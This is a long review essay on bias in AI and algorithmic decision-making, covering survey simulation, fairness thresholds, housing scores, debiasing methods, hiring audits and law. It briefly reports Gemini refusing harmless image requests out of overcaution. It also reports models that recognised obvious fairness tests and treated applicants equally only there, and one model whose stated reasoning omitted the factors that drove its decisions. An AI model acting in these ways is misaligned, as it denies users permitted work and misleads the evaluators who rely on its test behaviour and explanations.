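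Later tests showed that a model can match a survey's average answers and still misrepresent the people surveyed. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT imitate respondents who rated social and political groups from 0 to 100. The averages were close to the real survey's, but the simulated answers varied less. When the researchers estimated how traits such as age or party related to the ratings, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real people, and about a third of these had the opposite sign. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later.

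In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared the answers of four models with those of 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The models' answers were often closer to what outsiders imagine a group's members think than to what the members said. People seldom state their race or disability when they write, so a model asked to answer "as a blind person" may draw on what sighted people have written about blindness. The models' answers also varied less than those of the group's members.

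Other simulations exaggerate a group's traits. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) counted a simulation as a caricature if its text differed from the model's default answer on a topic and leaned heavily towards what the model generally associated with the group. They found that GPT-4 was especially prone to this when it imitated political or marginalised groups on uncontroversial topics. For example, a simulated conservative might bring up tax in a conversation about cooking.

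These studies used different models, and ChatGPT, unlike the original GPT-3, had been trained in conversation, which may explain some of the lost variety. Neither fault follows from the argument for fidelity, which requires differences of the right size. But both weaken the case for leaving a model alone, since its unedited output may contain other people's stereotypes of a group instead of the group's own opinions. Researchers have to check that output against real respondents' answers, which are scarcest for small or rarely surveyed groups, where a substitute would be most useful.

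### Keeping the predictor and changing its use

A college wants to predict how well each applicant will do, and may also want to admit more people from a disadvantaged group. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that the college should use the same predictor whether or not it has the second aim. They write that such a decision-maker "should not change the choice of estimator" (quoted in Eidelson), only how it uses the predictions.

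In the proof, the college has K places and cares how well its students do and how many come from group B. Once it has fixed the number of places for B, it can only improve the results by choosing the applicants in each group who are most likely to succeed, and for that it needs the most accurate ranking available. This is true whatever number it gave to B. A college that cares a great deal about equality and one that does not care at all should therefore use the same ranking and differ only in where they cut it off.

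Suppose a college gives four of its ten places to group B, which has ten applicants. Four of them have a 70% chance of success and six have a 50% chance, and the only recorded difference between them is whether they took advanced mathematics. Using an accurate predictor, the college picks the four stronger applicants, of whom 2.8 should succeed on average. A developer might delete the mathematics column because the course is more common in group A, which widens the gap between the two groups' predictions. The college would then have to choose among ten applicants who all seem to have a 58% chance, so it would admit the same number of students from B, but only 2.3 of them would succeed on average.

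Kleinberg and colleagues apply this even to race. The same school record can predict different results in different groups, and a model without data on race has to use one rule for everybody. They tested this by predicting college grades from the records of American students who had been in eighth grade in 1988. At any given share of Black students in the admitted class, the students selected using the predictor that included race went on to do better than those selected using the one that left it out.

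The argument assumes that the label measures what the decision-maker cares about. Arrests do not reliably measure crime where policing is uneven. If two Black defendants are equally likely to reoffend but one lives on a heavily patrolled street, the model will rank that defendant as the greater risk, and a more lenient threshold for all Black defendants will not change the order. Similarly, a lower cut-off for Black patients would have brought more of them into the hospital programme that selected by predicted cost, but it would still have passed over those who were too poor to travel to a clinic, so both cases need a better label.

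The proof also covers only who gets a place and how well they do, so it doesn't address objections to the reason for a choice. Hellman objects to an insurer setting a woman's premium based on the abuse she has suffered, however accurate the prediction. Her objection would still apply if the insurer set a separate, more generous threshold for women, because it would still rank abused women below other women.

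Finally, adjusting the threshold protects people from harm only if someone does it. A vendor may sell an accurate score to courts or employers who apply one threshold to everyone, either because they never considered using different ones or because the law forbids it. A program that writes text or draws pictures often has no threshold to adjust, because its user receives the output directly.

### Google's images of people

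Google met this problem in February 2024, just after its chatbot Gemini gained the ability to generate pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported that Gemini produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Google paused the feature on a Thursday and gave an explanation the next day, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

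Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, reasoning that it has users all over the world and that someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests that should not produce a range, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had meant it to refuse pictures of any group.

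The correction falsified history and worked against its own purpose. The Nazi state was built on a doctrine of racial superiority, and a picture that shows its army as diverse hides that. An accurate image would have better served someone who wanted to teach children about racism.

Switching off all correction would not have guaranteed accuracy either. In Stable Diffusion's pictures, for instance, financial managers were white men far more often than they are in the United States. Even a company that only wanted its pictures to match the workforce would have had to correct that model. Google's mistake was to apply the same correction whatever the user asked for.

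### Which world an answer describes

Historians who use Ranke-4B know that they are asking about the past. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a picture of a financial manager may want a typical manager of today, an illustration for a recruitment leaflet or just a face for a slide. The picture has no label explaining which of these it represents, but it can still change the user's beliefs. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people who had seen Stable Diffusion's pictures became more likely to think of a financial manager as a white man. This effect on beliefs is the strongest objection to reproducing the record in a product for everyone. It applies even to accurate output, because Eidelson's self-fulfilling stereotypes can begin with accurate beliefs.

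Models can also repeat old prejudices when nobody has asked for a historical perspective. The Oxford Internet Institute's *‘We can see a savage’* found that AI models dismissed traditional wedding clothing as "costume" and used language that made colonised peoples seem childlike, although their training material included modern criticism of colonialism as well as colonial archives. Such phrases would be evidence in a study of colonial writing, but a museum visitor who read them in a caption would take them for the museum's own description.

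It is also unclear which record a general-purpose model should reproduce. Garg and colleagues found that word associations follow people's stereotypes about occupations more closely than they follow employment figures. A model that copies its corpus therefore gives the stereotypes to someone simulating public opinion, who wants them, but also to someone asking who works as a nurse, who wants the employment figures.

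For text, a developer can often answer the objection by having the model state the date and the standard. An answer about nurses can give the current share of women, describe how writers in 1910 portrayed nurses, and separate both from any opinion about who should do the job. A single picture cannot do this because it cannot show a proportion. If 100 people each ask for a picture of one financial manager, a generator that follows the American figures will draw about 44 men and 56 women, but each person will see only one. A generator that always draws the more common sex will show all 100 people a woman.

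The record does not determine what a single picture of a financial manager should show. A picture of a Black woman would not be false, because some financial managers are Black women, whereas a picture of a Black Nazi officer misrepresents what kind of regime it was. Developers therefore have more freedom in depicting financial managers than Nazi officers, though governments that demand neutral output would still have to say whether neutral means the workforce's proportions or an even mix. Developers lose that freedom when the user asks about the proportions themselves. If a student wants 20 pictures to illustrate who works in aerospace engineering, where women are a small minority, an even mix of men and women would misinform the student, who might conclude that the profession already had equal numbers of each.

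## The view that "bias" misnames the problem

The disputes so far have been about which biases to remove and why. Some critics reject the aim of removing bias, although they worry about the same disadvantaged groups as the researchers who pursue it. They think the word "bias" turns questions about harm and power into questions about data quality.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and compared the harm each gave as its motive with the harm its technique could measure or reduce. Some harms are allocational, as when a system unfairly denies a group jobs or loans. Others are representational, as when it stereotypes, demeans or ignores a group. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four had a technique that dealt with it. Many cited the risk that stereotypes in word vectors would affect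 programs that sort résumés, but did not measure whether they did. Another 23 papers gave a vague motive or none.

The papers also used "racial bias" for different things. Vectors that place African American names near unpleasant words affect how software portrays Black people, whereas a filter that rates tweets in African American English as more offensive affects Black people who write. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which system behaviours are harmful, how, to whom and why. One could answer that the filter deletes more posts by speakers of the dialect, pushes them to write differently and confirms an old belief that their English is bad. A paper that reports only a gap in accuracy gives no reason to care more about this dialect than about any other text the software handles badly.

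Judging by Ghosh and Wilson's review, most researchers have not met this demand. But a researcher could meet it and still use the word "bias". Blodgett and colleagues go further and object that fairness techniques take a system's existence for granted and leave decisions about it to technologists.

### A queue for housing

American local authorities that want certain federal housing funds must assess homeless people in a standard way, so that the most vulnerable get priority. Many adopted the VI-SPDAT, a survey that two consulting groups created in 2013. A case manager asks about matters such as ambulance rides, drug use, debts and contact with the police, and the answers add up to a score from 0 to 17. A higher score means greater vulnerability and usually an earlier offer of a home. The scoring rule is fixed rather than learned from data, but the survey raises the same questions as a trained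 model, and one county has since replaced it with such a model.

The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing…* (2023) analysed more than 130,000 of these surveys from the Los Angeles area. In 2021, 39% of white adults reached the highest-priority group, compared with 35% of Latino and 33% of Black adults. Among people under 25, the figures were 67%, 56% and 46%. Yet LAist (2019) reported that about one in 40 Black residents was homeless, compared with one in 250 white residents.

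University researchers working with the city's homelessness agency later compared survey scores with events such as jail or death. They found that the survey favoured white people and was "not much more accurate than a random guess", according to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024). They treated this as a measurement fault and proposed new questions and scoring that they thought could substantially reduce the bias.

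Blodgett and colleagues would have the developer start by naming the harm, which might be that a Black person waits longer on the street than an equally vulnerable white person. If that is the harm, equal average scores are the wrong target unless the groups are equally vulnerable. The developer would also need data on who gets a home. The Markup could not determine exactly how scores affected who got one, because the agency's data combined people who had found a home on their own with those it had placed. According to a 2018 report by the agency, Black people's share of its permanent housing was slightly larger than their share of the homeless population.

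### Who decides what the data records

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, object to calling bias a distortion in data, because this assumes an undistorted truth underneath. They argue that data always comes out of unequal social relations. In 2015, for example, Facebook cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans because its software did not recognise their names as real. A developer who blamed biased data would add more Indigenous names to it, but Miceli and colleagues would ask who decides what a real name is, and whether Facebook needs a rule about it.

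They make a similar complaint about research on the people who label data, much of which tries to detect and correct labellers' personal prejudices. Labellers they interviewed in Argentina earned about $1.80 an hour, and those on online platforms risk a ban if they depart from instructions. Correcting the labellers will not improve a client's bad categories.

In 2018, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum called work on bias "a seductive diversion." Nissenbaum had helped write the 1996 definition of bias in computer systems. As Miceli and colleagues explain the argument, nobody can fully remove bias from software in a biased society, so trying to do so distracts researchers from a more basic question: "should we be building these systems at all?" For instance, face recognition that worked equally well on every skin tone could make it easier for police to track Black people.

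In the housing survey, the argument from power applies to the interview. The agency told case managers not to volunteer the score or how it worked. The case managers asked about drugs and the police on behalf of the system that controlled the housing. Dennis Culhane, a professor of social policy, thinks Black people may be more reluctant to answer such questions. Chantel Jones, a Black woman living in a shelter, scored too low for housing in her first interview. She later discussed her drinking and mental health with a case manager she trusted more, scored higher, and moved into a studio apartment about a year afterwards.

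Her first score was low because she did not trust the person asking, which supports Miceli and colleagues' account of where data comes from. But the score was still an error, and calling it one assumes that there is a fact about how vulnerable she was. If no record could be closer to the truth than another, nobody could say that the survey had underrated her. Miceli and colleagues' more modest claim, that people with power choose the questions and categories, does not need that premise. The proposed revision of the survey applied the modest claim by adding assurances that a "yes" would not lead to punishment.

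Eric Rice, one of the researchers improving the survey, says that the real problem is the shortage of housing. He is probably right, but the shortage also makes a ranking hard to avoid. While there are fewer homes than homeless people, somebody has to choose who gets one, and scrapping the tool would leave that choice to case managers or to the order of arrival. According to *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025), governments in North America required coordinated systems partly to replace such ad hoc arrangements. Case managers also have favourites, and a worker who matched people with homes in Los Angeles described some who were notorious for giving everyone on their caseload a 17. Powles and Nissenbaum's question has more force against face recognition, because a police force that gives it up does not then have to share out something scarce by other means.

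### Judging a tool by its effects

*Conservative AI and social inequality* (Zajko, 2020) points out that sociologists have more specific terms than "bias" for the ways inequality reproduces itself. Structural theories of racism, for example, locate racism in institutions and practices that keep some racial groups below others, whatever anyone intends. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022) concludes that using an algorithm is racially discriminatory if it harms marginalised people in ways that add to this hierarchy. Tests that compare error rates cannot detect such harm. If a company promotes Black employees less often because of racism, a perfect model will predict fewer promotions for Black applicants and make no errors for any group.

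Their concern is close to Eidelson's objection to patterned inequality, and it can justify treating groups differently. They endorse a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq to set a higher risk threshold for Black suspects, because harsh treatment by the courts does more damage to Black communities. Suppose that jailing someone who would otherwise commit a crime prevents 100 units of harm, and that jailing anyone causes 30 units if the person is white and 40 if the person is Black. Jailing then prevents more harm than it causes, on average, when the risk that the person would commit a crime is above 30% for white people and 40% for Black people.

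Hellman objects that a benefit to some members of a group cannot generally make up for unfairness to others. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness may not be the central value in opposing racism, which is a large concession. Under the two thresholds, a white defendant with a 35% risk goes to jail while a Black defendant with the same risk is released. The white defendant can reasonably object that the state of other people's neighbourhoods should not decide his case.

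A developer who took the structural view would judge a housing tool by who gets help. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) uses this test for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. In 2020 the county replaced the VI-SPDAT survey with a model that uses the county's own records, but not race, to predict jail stays, psychiatric and similar hospital stays, and frequent emergency visits over the next 12 months. On the old survey, Black clients had averaged 7.5 and white clients 8.4. On the new ten-point scale, Black clients averaged 7.1 and white clients 6.6. White clients still enrolled with housing providers more often, so the change in scores did not mean that the county had solved the problem.

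| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled, before the new model | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled, after the new model | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Took a short survey as well | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Enrolled, among those who took the short survey | 15.4% | 30.0% |

The county gives the short survey mainly to people on whom it has few records, and then ranks them by the higher of their two scores. White clients were more likely to have few records. The table implies that about 20% of Black clients and 21% of white clients enrolled among people who did not take the short survey, so most of the remaining gap arose among those who did. White clients were also more likely to have a disability or to have been homeless for a long time, which can affect eligibility. The comparison cannot isolate the model's effect, because the pandemic began in the same year and the short survey accounts for only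 399 assessments.

After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for such differences in eligibility, the racial gap among people who took the short survey was no longer statistically significant, mostly because the estimate had become less precise. A reformer might accept a gap that eligibility explained, but Kassam and Marino would still ask whether the eligibility rules themselves leave more Black people on the street.

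### Favouring groups that were wronged

*Algorithmic Reparation*, by two sociologists and a computer scientist, goes further. It argues that software cannot be neutral in an unequal society, and that developers should deliberately use bias in favour of the people society has held back. In the writers' view, Amazon's recruiting tool should have treated gender as a main variable and raised the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. If that were impossible, they argue, employers should not use machine learning to hire people.

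In Los Angeles, a developer who followed this advice might add points to Black applicants' scores, because the homelessness agency found that structural racism had helped make so many Black residents homeless. The developer would then have to decide how many points to add, and whether Latino applicants or recent immigrants from Africa should get them too. Hellman's and Eidelson's principles could give different answers about the immigrants.

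*Algorithmic Reparation* acknowledges that legal reparation normally requires an identifiable wrongdoer and victim, but argues that structural wrongs rarely take this form. That is true of much racial inequality, but it leaves the developer without the usual way of working out who owes how much to whom. The burden on others is also harder to justify here than at Amazon, because each home that goes to one homeless person is unavailable to another, who may be just as ill and has probably wronged nobody. Cheng and colleagues cite interviews in which service providers put vulnerability ahead of race, while policymakers wanted to reduce racial disparities. Building more homes for Black residents would provide reparation without taking anything from others in the queue, but a developer cannot do that by changing a score.

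### What critics and reformers both need

Advocates in Los Angeles had questioned the scores for years, relying mostly on anecdotes. The Markup got the data through public records requests, and soon after it published the racial gaps, the city council unanimously called for a plan to reform the system. The agency missed its April 2023 deadline, but it stopped giving priority strictly by score and began to consider anyone with at least 8 points. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that the agency has also adopted a revised survey. Critics of power have good reason to want such measurements, because an agency can dispute a general complaint about racism more easily than a gap in its own records.

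People can measure a system's bias and still ask whether the system should exist. *Algorithmic Reparation* describes how the Algorithmic Justice League, an American campaign group, audited face recognition and led several companies to make their software more accurate for dark-skinned women. The group also campaigned against any police use of face recognition, and the wider campaign won moratoria from companies and legislators.

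Both camps ask for better documentation. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), which deals with power in language research, recommends a "data biography" that records who collected the data, where, when, how and why. It also asks researchers to define the kind of bias they study, much as Fazelpour and Danks ask them to name their standard.

Some reformers have also taken up structural concerns. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* presents a test for rankings whose formula is secret. It checks whether people's positions still depend on their group after allowing for facts relevant to the task. Someone has to decide which facts are relevant. In Los Angeles, one housing organisation had a client who was dying of cancer but might have scored low because they had not been homeless for long. Blodgett and colleagues would have developers ask homeless people how much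 illness and time spent homeless should each count, and developers could do this before running the test.

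## What attempts to remove bias achieve and cost

After deciding which differences between groups a system should ignore, developers can try to make it ignore them by changing the data, the training or the finished model. Most of these methods improve the score their inventors chose, but showing that they leave anyone better off is much harder.

### Deleting the group or changing the records

The simplest method is to delete the column that records race or sex, but this fails when other columns carry the same information. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a college whose past reviewers passed 60% of group A and 40% of group B. In group B, 80% live in the north of the city, and in group A, 80% live in the south. A model given only the district predicts a pass rate of 44% for the north and 56% for the south. Its predictions average 46.4% for group B and 53.6% for group A,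 so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 7.2. In general, if the remaining data indicates the correct group for a share a of each group's members, the gap is (2a − 1)² times the original. When a is 95%, the gap is 16.2 points.

Language models can find such clues in ordinary prose. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Removing names and pronouns had little effect on the differences in ratings between groups, and language models could still infer applicants' race and sex accurately from the remaining text. This doesn't prove that the ratings depended on the inference, because some groups may have had stronger applicants.

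In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymous résumés about membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over otherwise identical applicants linked to Georgetown or Emory. A developer could delete colleges too, but a college is also a qualification, and deleting more of these clues leaves the model with less information about applicants' ability.

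Another approach keeps the columns and changes how much each record counts. One common rule gives every record the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label),

which makes group and label unrelated in the weighted data. In the example, half the applicants belong to B, half of all applicants passed, and a fifth of all applicants are members of B who passed. Each of those 40 people gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25 and so they count as 50. Relabelling reaches the same balance by changing ten of B's fails to passes and ten of A's passes to fails, usually for applicants near the borderline. Both methods treat the recorded gap as false, so, like Blum and Stangl's fairness constraint, they can improve accuracy if biased reviewers caused it but not if unequal schooling did.

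### Subtracting a direction

Word vectors have no column for sex that one could delete. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed finding the direction in which pairs such as "she" and "he" differ, and removing it from words that ought to be neutral. If g is a vector of length 1 in that direction, a word's vector v becomes

v′ = v − (v · g)g.

After a further step that makes "she" and "he" differ only along g, "nurse" is equally close to both.

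Three years later, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that this hid much of the bias instead of removing it. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first of which measures gender. "Nurse" is (0.5, 0.8), "receptionist" is (0.4, 0.7) and "captain" is (−0.5, −0.6). Setting the first number to zero leaves 0.8, 0.7 and −0.6, so "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". In real embeddings, Gonen and Goldberg found that the correction fixed the measure of bias, which was closeness to "she" or "he", but words that had leaned female still clustered together, and a simple classifier could learn to tell them from words that had leaned male.

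Karvonen and Marks apply similar geometry to the internal activity of modern language models. As a model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researchers average these lists over texts about White people and over texts about Black people, subtract one average from the other, and rescale the result to get a direction u of length 1. They then compute b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. While the model reads a résumé, they change each list v to

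v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

If texts about White people average 3 along this direction and texts about Black people average 1, the midpoint is 2, and candidates at 2.8 and 1.2 both move to 2. Karvonen and Marks do the same for gender, at every layer and every token.

The researchers gave four open models real résumés and anti-bias instructions. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, one model, Mistral Small, selected Black candidates for interviews 11 percentage points more often than otherwise identical White candidates. The edit reduced the gaps in all the tests to below 2.5 points, and typically below 1. It also worked when a college was the only clue to race, although the researchers had found the direction using explicit signals such as names. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B and 3.7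 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder version that set the value along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint severely impaired the Gemma-3 models.

Gonen and Goldberg's objection is weaker here, because Karvonen and Marks measured decisions rather than distances between vectors. Other traces of race probably remain in the models' activity, but in these tests they had little effect on who got an interview. The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer who rents a closed model can't use it.

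### What preference training leaves behind

Chatbot developers try to remove bias mainly through preference training, in which annotators choose the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide the chatbot's training. Annotators will reject an open insult, but they are less likely to notice a pattern that shows up only across hundreds of answers, each harmless on its own.

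Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, looked for such patterns in eight models with this kind of training. On an established test of stereotyping, GPT-4 correctly answered that it had too little information in 98% of ambiguous cases. The researchers then gave the models lists of words and asked them to write one of two names or labels after each. If a model gives Julia six home words and two office words, and gives Ben one home word and five office words, its bias is

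6/8 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.58.

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. The models showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

That reply is weaker evidence of racism than it looks, because "black" is also a colour that English speakers associate with gloom. When Bai and colleagues used African names instead, the bias was smaller but did not disappear. Their decision tests are more informative. They had a model write short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often gave the executive post to the White candidate. The models' choices disadvantaged the marginalised group more often than chance, though the bias was weaker than in the word lists. Because the models had to assign one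 person to each role, the tests could detect a slight preference that might not matter if a real application showed who was better qualified.

Later research mostly supports this. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found minimal open stereotyping but significant hidden associations in models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces some of these associations. Hofmann and colleagues also found that models that described African Americans favourably when the group was named still linked their dialect with laziness. Preference training can therefore spare users open insults without changing how a model treats people when nobody mentions race.

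### Filters that remove a dialect

Developers can also try to make a model produce less offensive text. In 2021 Albert Xu and colleagues tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, including further training on text that a classifier had rated harmless. Afterwards the model was worse at predicting text in general, and the decline was larger for African American English and for text that mentioned minority groups. Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind reported a similar loss that year. The classifiers had learned to treat the dialect, or the mention of a group, as a sign of abuse, so the methods also steered the models away from harmless writing.

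Outsiders cannot tell whether this still holds for the leading models, because their developers publish neither the training text nor the filters. Today's models are far larger and may have been trained on enough of the dialect to make up for what filters delete. But the cause remains wherever a filter still mistakes dialect for abuse. A developer could check for this by comparing how much text the filter deletes from each dialect. Where the damage persists, speakers of the dialect would notice that the model understands them less well than it understands other people.

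### Treating groups alike when they differ

Some corrections teach a model to deny real differences. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group membership. They wrote 16,000 questions to measure what those tests miss. In one, a clothing store bans headwear for employees, and the model must choose which item the store might refuse to allow: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The correct answer is the baseball cap, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

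Each of the eight question sets has 1,000 questions where the groups differ and 1,000 where they should get the same answer. If a model picks the right group in 600 of the first kind, its difference awareness is 60%. If it also wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the second kind, its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 75%. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 95% on the older fairness tests but rarely reached 75% on either measure.

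Wang and colleagues then told three of the larger models to avoid bias, using four prompts from earlier research. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Anyone using it to study the workforce would get a wrong answer because of the prompt.

The loss is harder to judge on the four sets of questions about values. In one set, the question is whether there should be a greater effort to raise the share of Black or White Americans among management analysts, and the answer key gives "Black Americans" as correct. People who oppose affirmative action would reject the answer key and would not be troubled by a lower score. Wang and colleagues accept that such questions depend on values and advise users to choose the sets that fit their own.

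Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness on the affirmative action questions fell from 76.8% to an average of 24.8% across three follow-up prompts. Two of the prompts asked for an unbiased answer, and the other only repeated the question. The separate scores were 63.1%, 4.8% and 6.4%, but the paper's tables disagree about which prompt produced which score. The 63.1% probably came from repeating the question, since one prompt left several smaller models' scores almost unchanged. If so, the average understates the damage done by the two requests for an unbiased answer.

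Zhang and colleagues argue that the models have the ability but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. When they had GPT-5.6 Luna decide whether group membership mattered before answering, its difference awareness rose to 89.7%. But it decided that membership mattered in 96.7% of the questions, when it actually mattered in half, and its overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. Training may work better than prompting. *DART* (2026) raised a small Llama model's accuracy on such questions from 39.0% to 68.8%. It also found that gains in accuracy could make the model's explanations more harmful, so it added another training stage to repair them.

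### Audits of models that judge job applicants

To test whether all this affects decisions, researchers have most often studied hiring. They change the name on a résumé but not the qualifications, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did in their experiment with employers. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors and can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. Gaebler and colleagues gave eight chatbots altered versions of the Texas applications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call applicants for entry-level jobs. Two newer audits, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) and *Before a Human Reads the Name* by Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), compared several kinds of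 output.

| Audit | What the models did | Whom they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Matched résumés to jobs | White people and men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rated teaching applicants from 1 to 5 | Women and minorities, moderately |
| Karvonen and Marks | Chose whom to interview, given details about the employer | Black people and women, by up to 12 points |
| Gao and colleagues | Chose whom to call | White people and men in a 2023 model; nobody, or Black people and women, in later ones |
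| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rated, shortlisted and ranked applicants | Nobody, after correction for multiple tests |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salaries | Men, by 0.98% to 2.82% |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Tech Policy Lab's *TPL research on AI hiring bias sparks critical conversation* (2025) quotes an explanation that Wilson and Caliskan's models showed general social biases because they had no further training for hiring. Gao and colleagues' oldest model, GPT-3.5, chose White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black ones. It gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of 24,024 pairs; in the rest, it chose only the White applicant 953 times and only the Black one 443 times. A field experiment with more than 83,000 applications had found a gap of about the same size among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly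 favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' preference training overcorrected and later became more neutral. This is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023 and did not test the training itself.

The model's age cannot be the whole explanation, because Gaebler and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women and minorities. They gave it full applications with interview transcripts and asked for a rating, whereas Gao and colleagues gave it a short profile and asked for a yes or no. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the same version of ChatGPT; one found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none.

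What a model is asked to do matters too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) summarises other audits that found widespread preferences for women, including one by David Rozado that covered 22 models and 70 professions. Yet all five models that Keita and colleagues tested estimated higher salaries for men. When asked to estimate a salary, a model may predict what employers pay, and employers often pay women less. Keita and colleagues also used words like "decisive" in the men's résumés and words like "empathetic" in the women's. When they used the same words for both, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found that assertive language in job advertisements lowered women's scores in six open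 models.

Karvonen and Marks found that the effect of instructions against bias depends on context. In a bare test with such instructions, their models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added the employer's name, location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Removing Meta's phrases about diversity made little difference. The gap closed when the models had to reason first, but returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases where changing the candidate's race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its written reasoning never mentioned either.

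Vohra and Ravikiran tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no reliable gap in any of their 36 planned comparisons. Their prompts were minimal, so this result does not contradict Karvonen and Marks. They also found that obvious tests reveal little. When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. The models almost never called it that when the qualifications also varied. In those disguised rankings, being first on the list helped a candidate by 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the largest effect of race or sex, although the difference between the two could be chance.

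### Whom a correction helps

In Karvonen and Marks's tests, reducing bias did not help disadvantaged groups. If an employer used the most biased model tested to screen 1,000 Black and 1,000 equally qualified White applicants, the 11-point gap would give the Black applicants 110 more interviews. The edit would remove most of that advantage, which would benefit the White applicants. Gao and colleagues think a screener should favour neither group, while a supporter of algorithmic reparation might want to keep a preference for Black applicants. But even that supporter would have reason to worry about a preference that nobody chose and that changes with the description of the employer.

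Changing the label in the hospital software is more likely to help someone, because it would move places in a programme to sicker patients. There is less evidence that most other methods help. Moving a word's vector away from "she" may not change any decision about a woman, and a chatbot can pass a test it identifies as a test but still favour one group in ordinary use. Only 20 of the 189 papers in Ghosh and Wilson's review recommended ways to use their findings in real systems. The hiring audits come closer to real decisions, but all of them are simulations.

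An employer could find out more by running its own prompt and job advertisement on past applications, changing the names and the order of the applications, and counting how many applicants' results change. If a correction lowers that number without leading to worse hires, some applicants will get interviews they would otherwise have missed because of their names.

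## How law defines unacceptable bias, and who disputes it

An employer whose audit finds a gap between groups may break the law either by leaving it alone or by closing it. American and European law forbid only certain kinds of unequal treatment, on grounds such as race or sex, in fields such as work and housing. A model that prefers applicants with short commutes is biased in the broad sense, but an employer may use it unless it excludes a protected group without good reason.

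### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that appears neutral but disproportionately disadvantages a protected group without a sufficient justification. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

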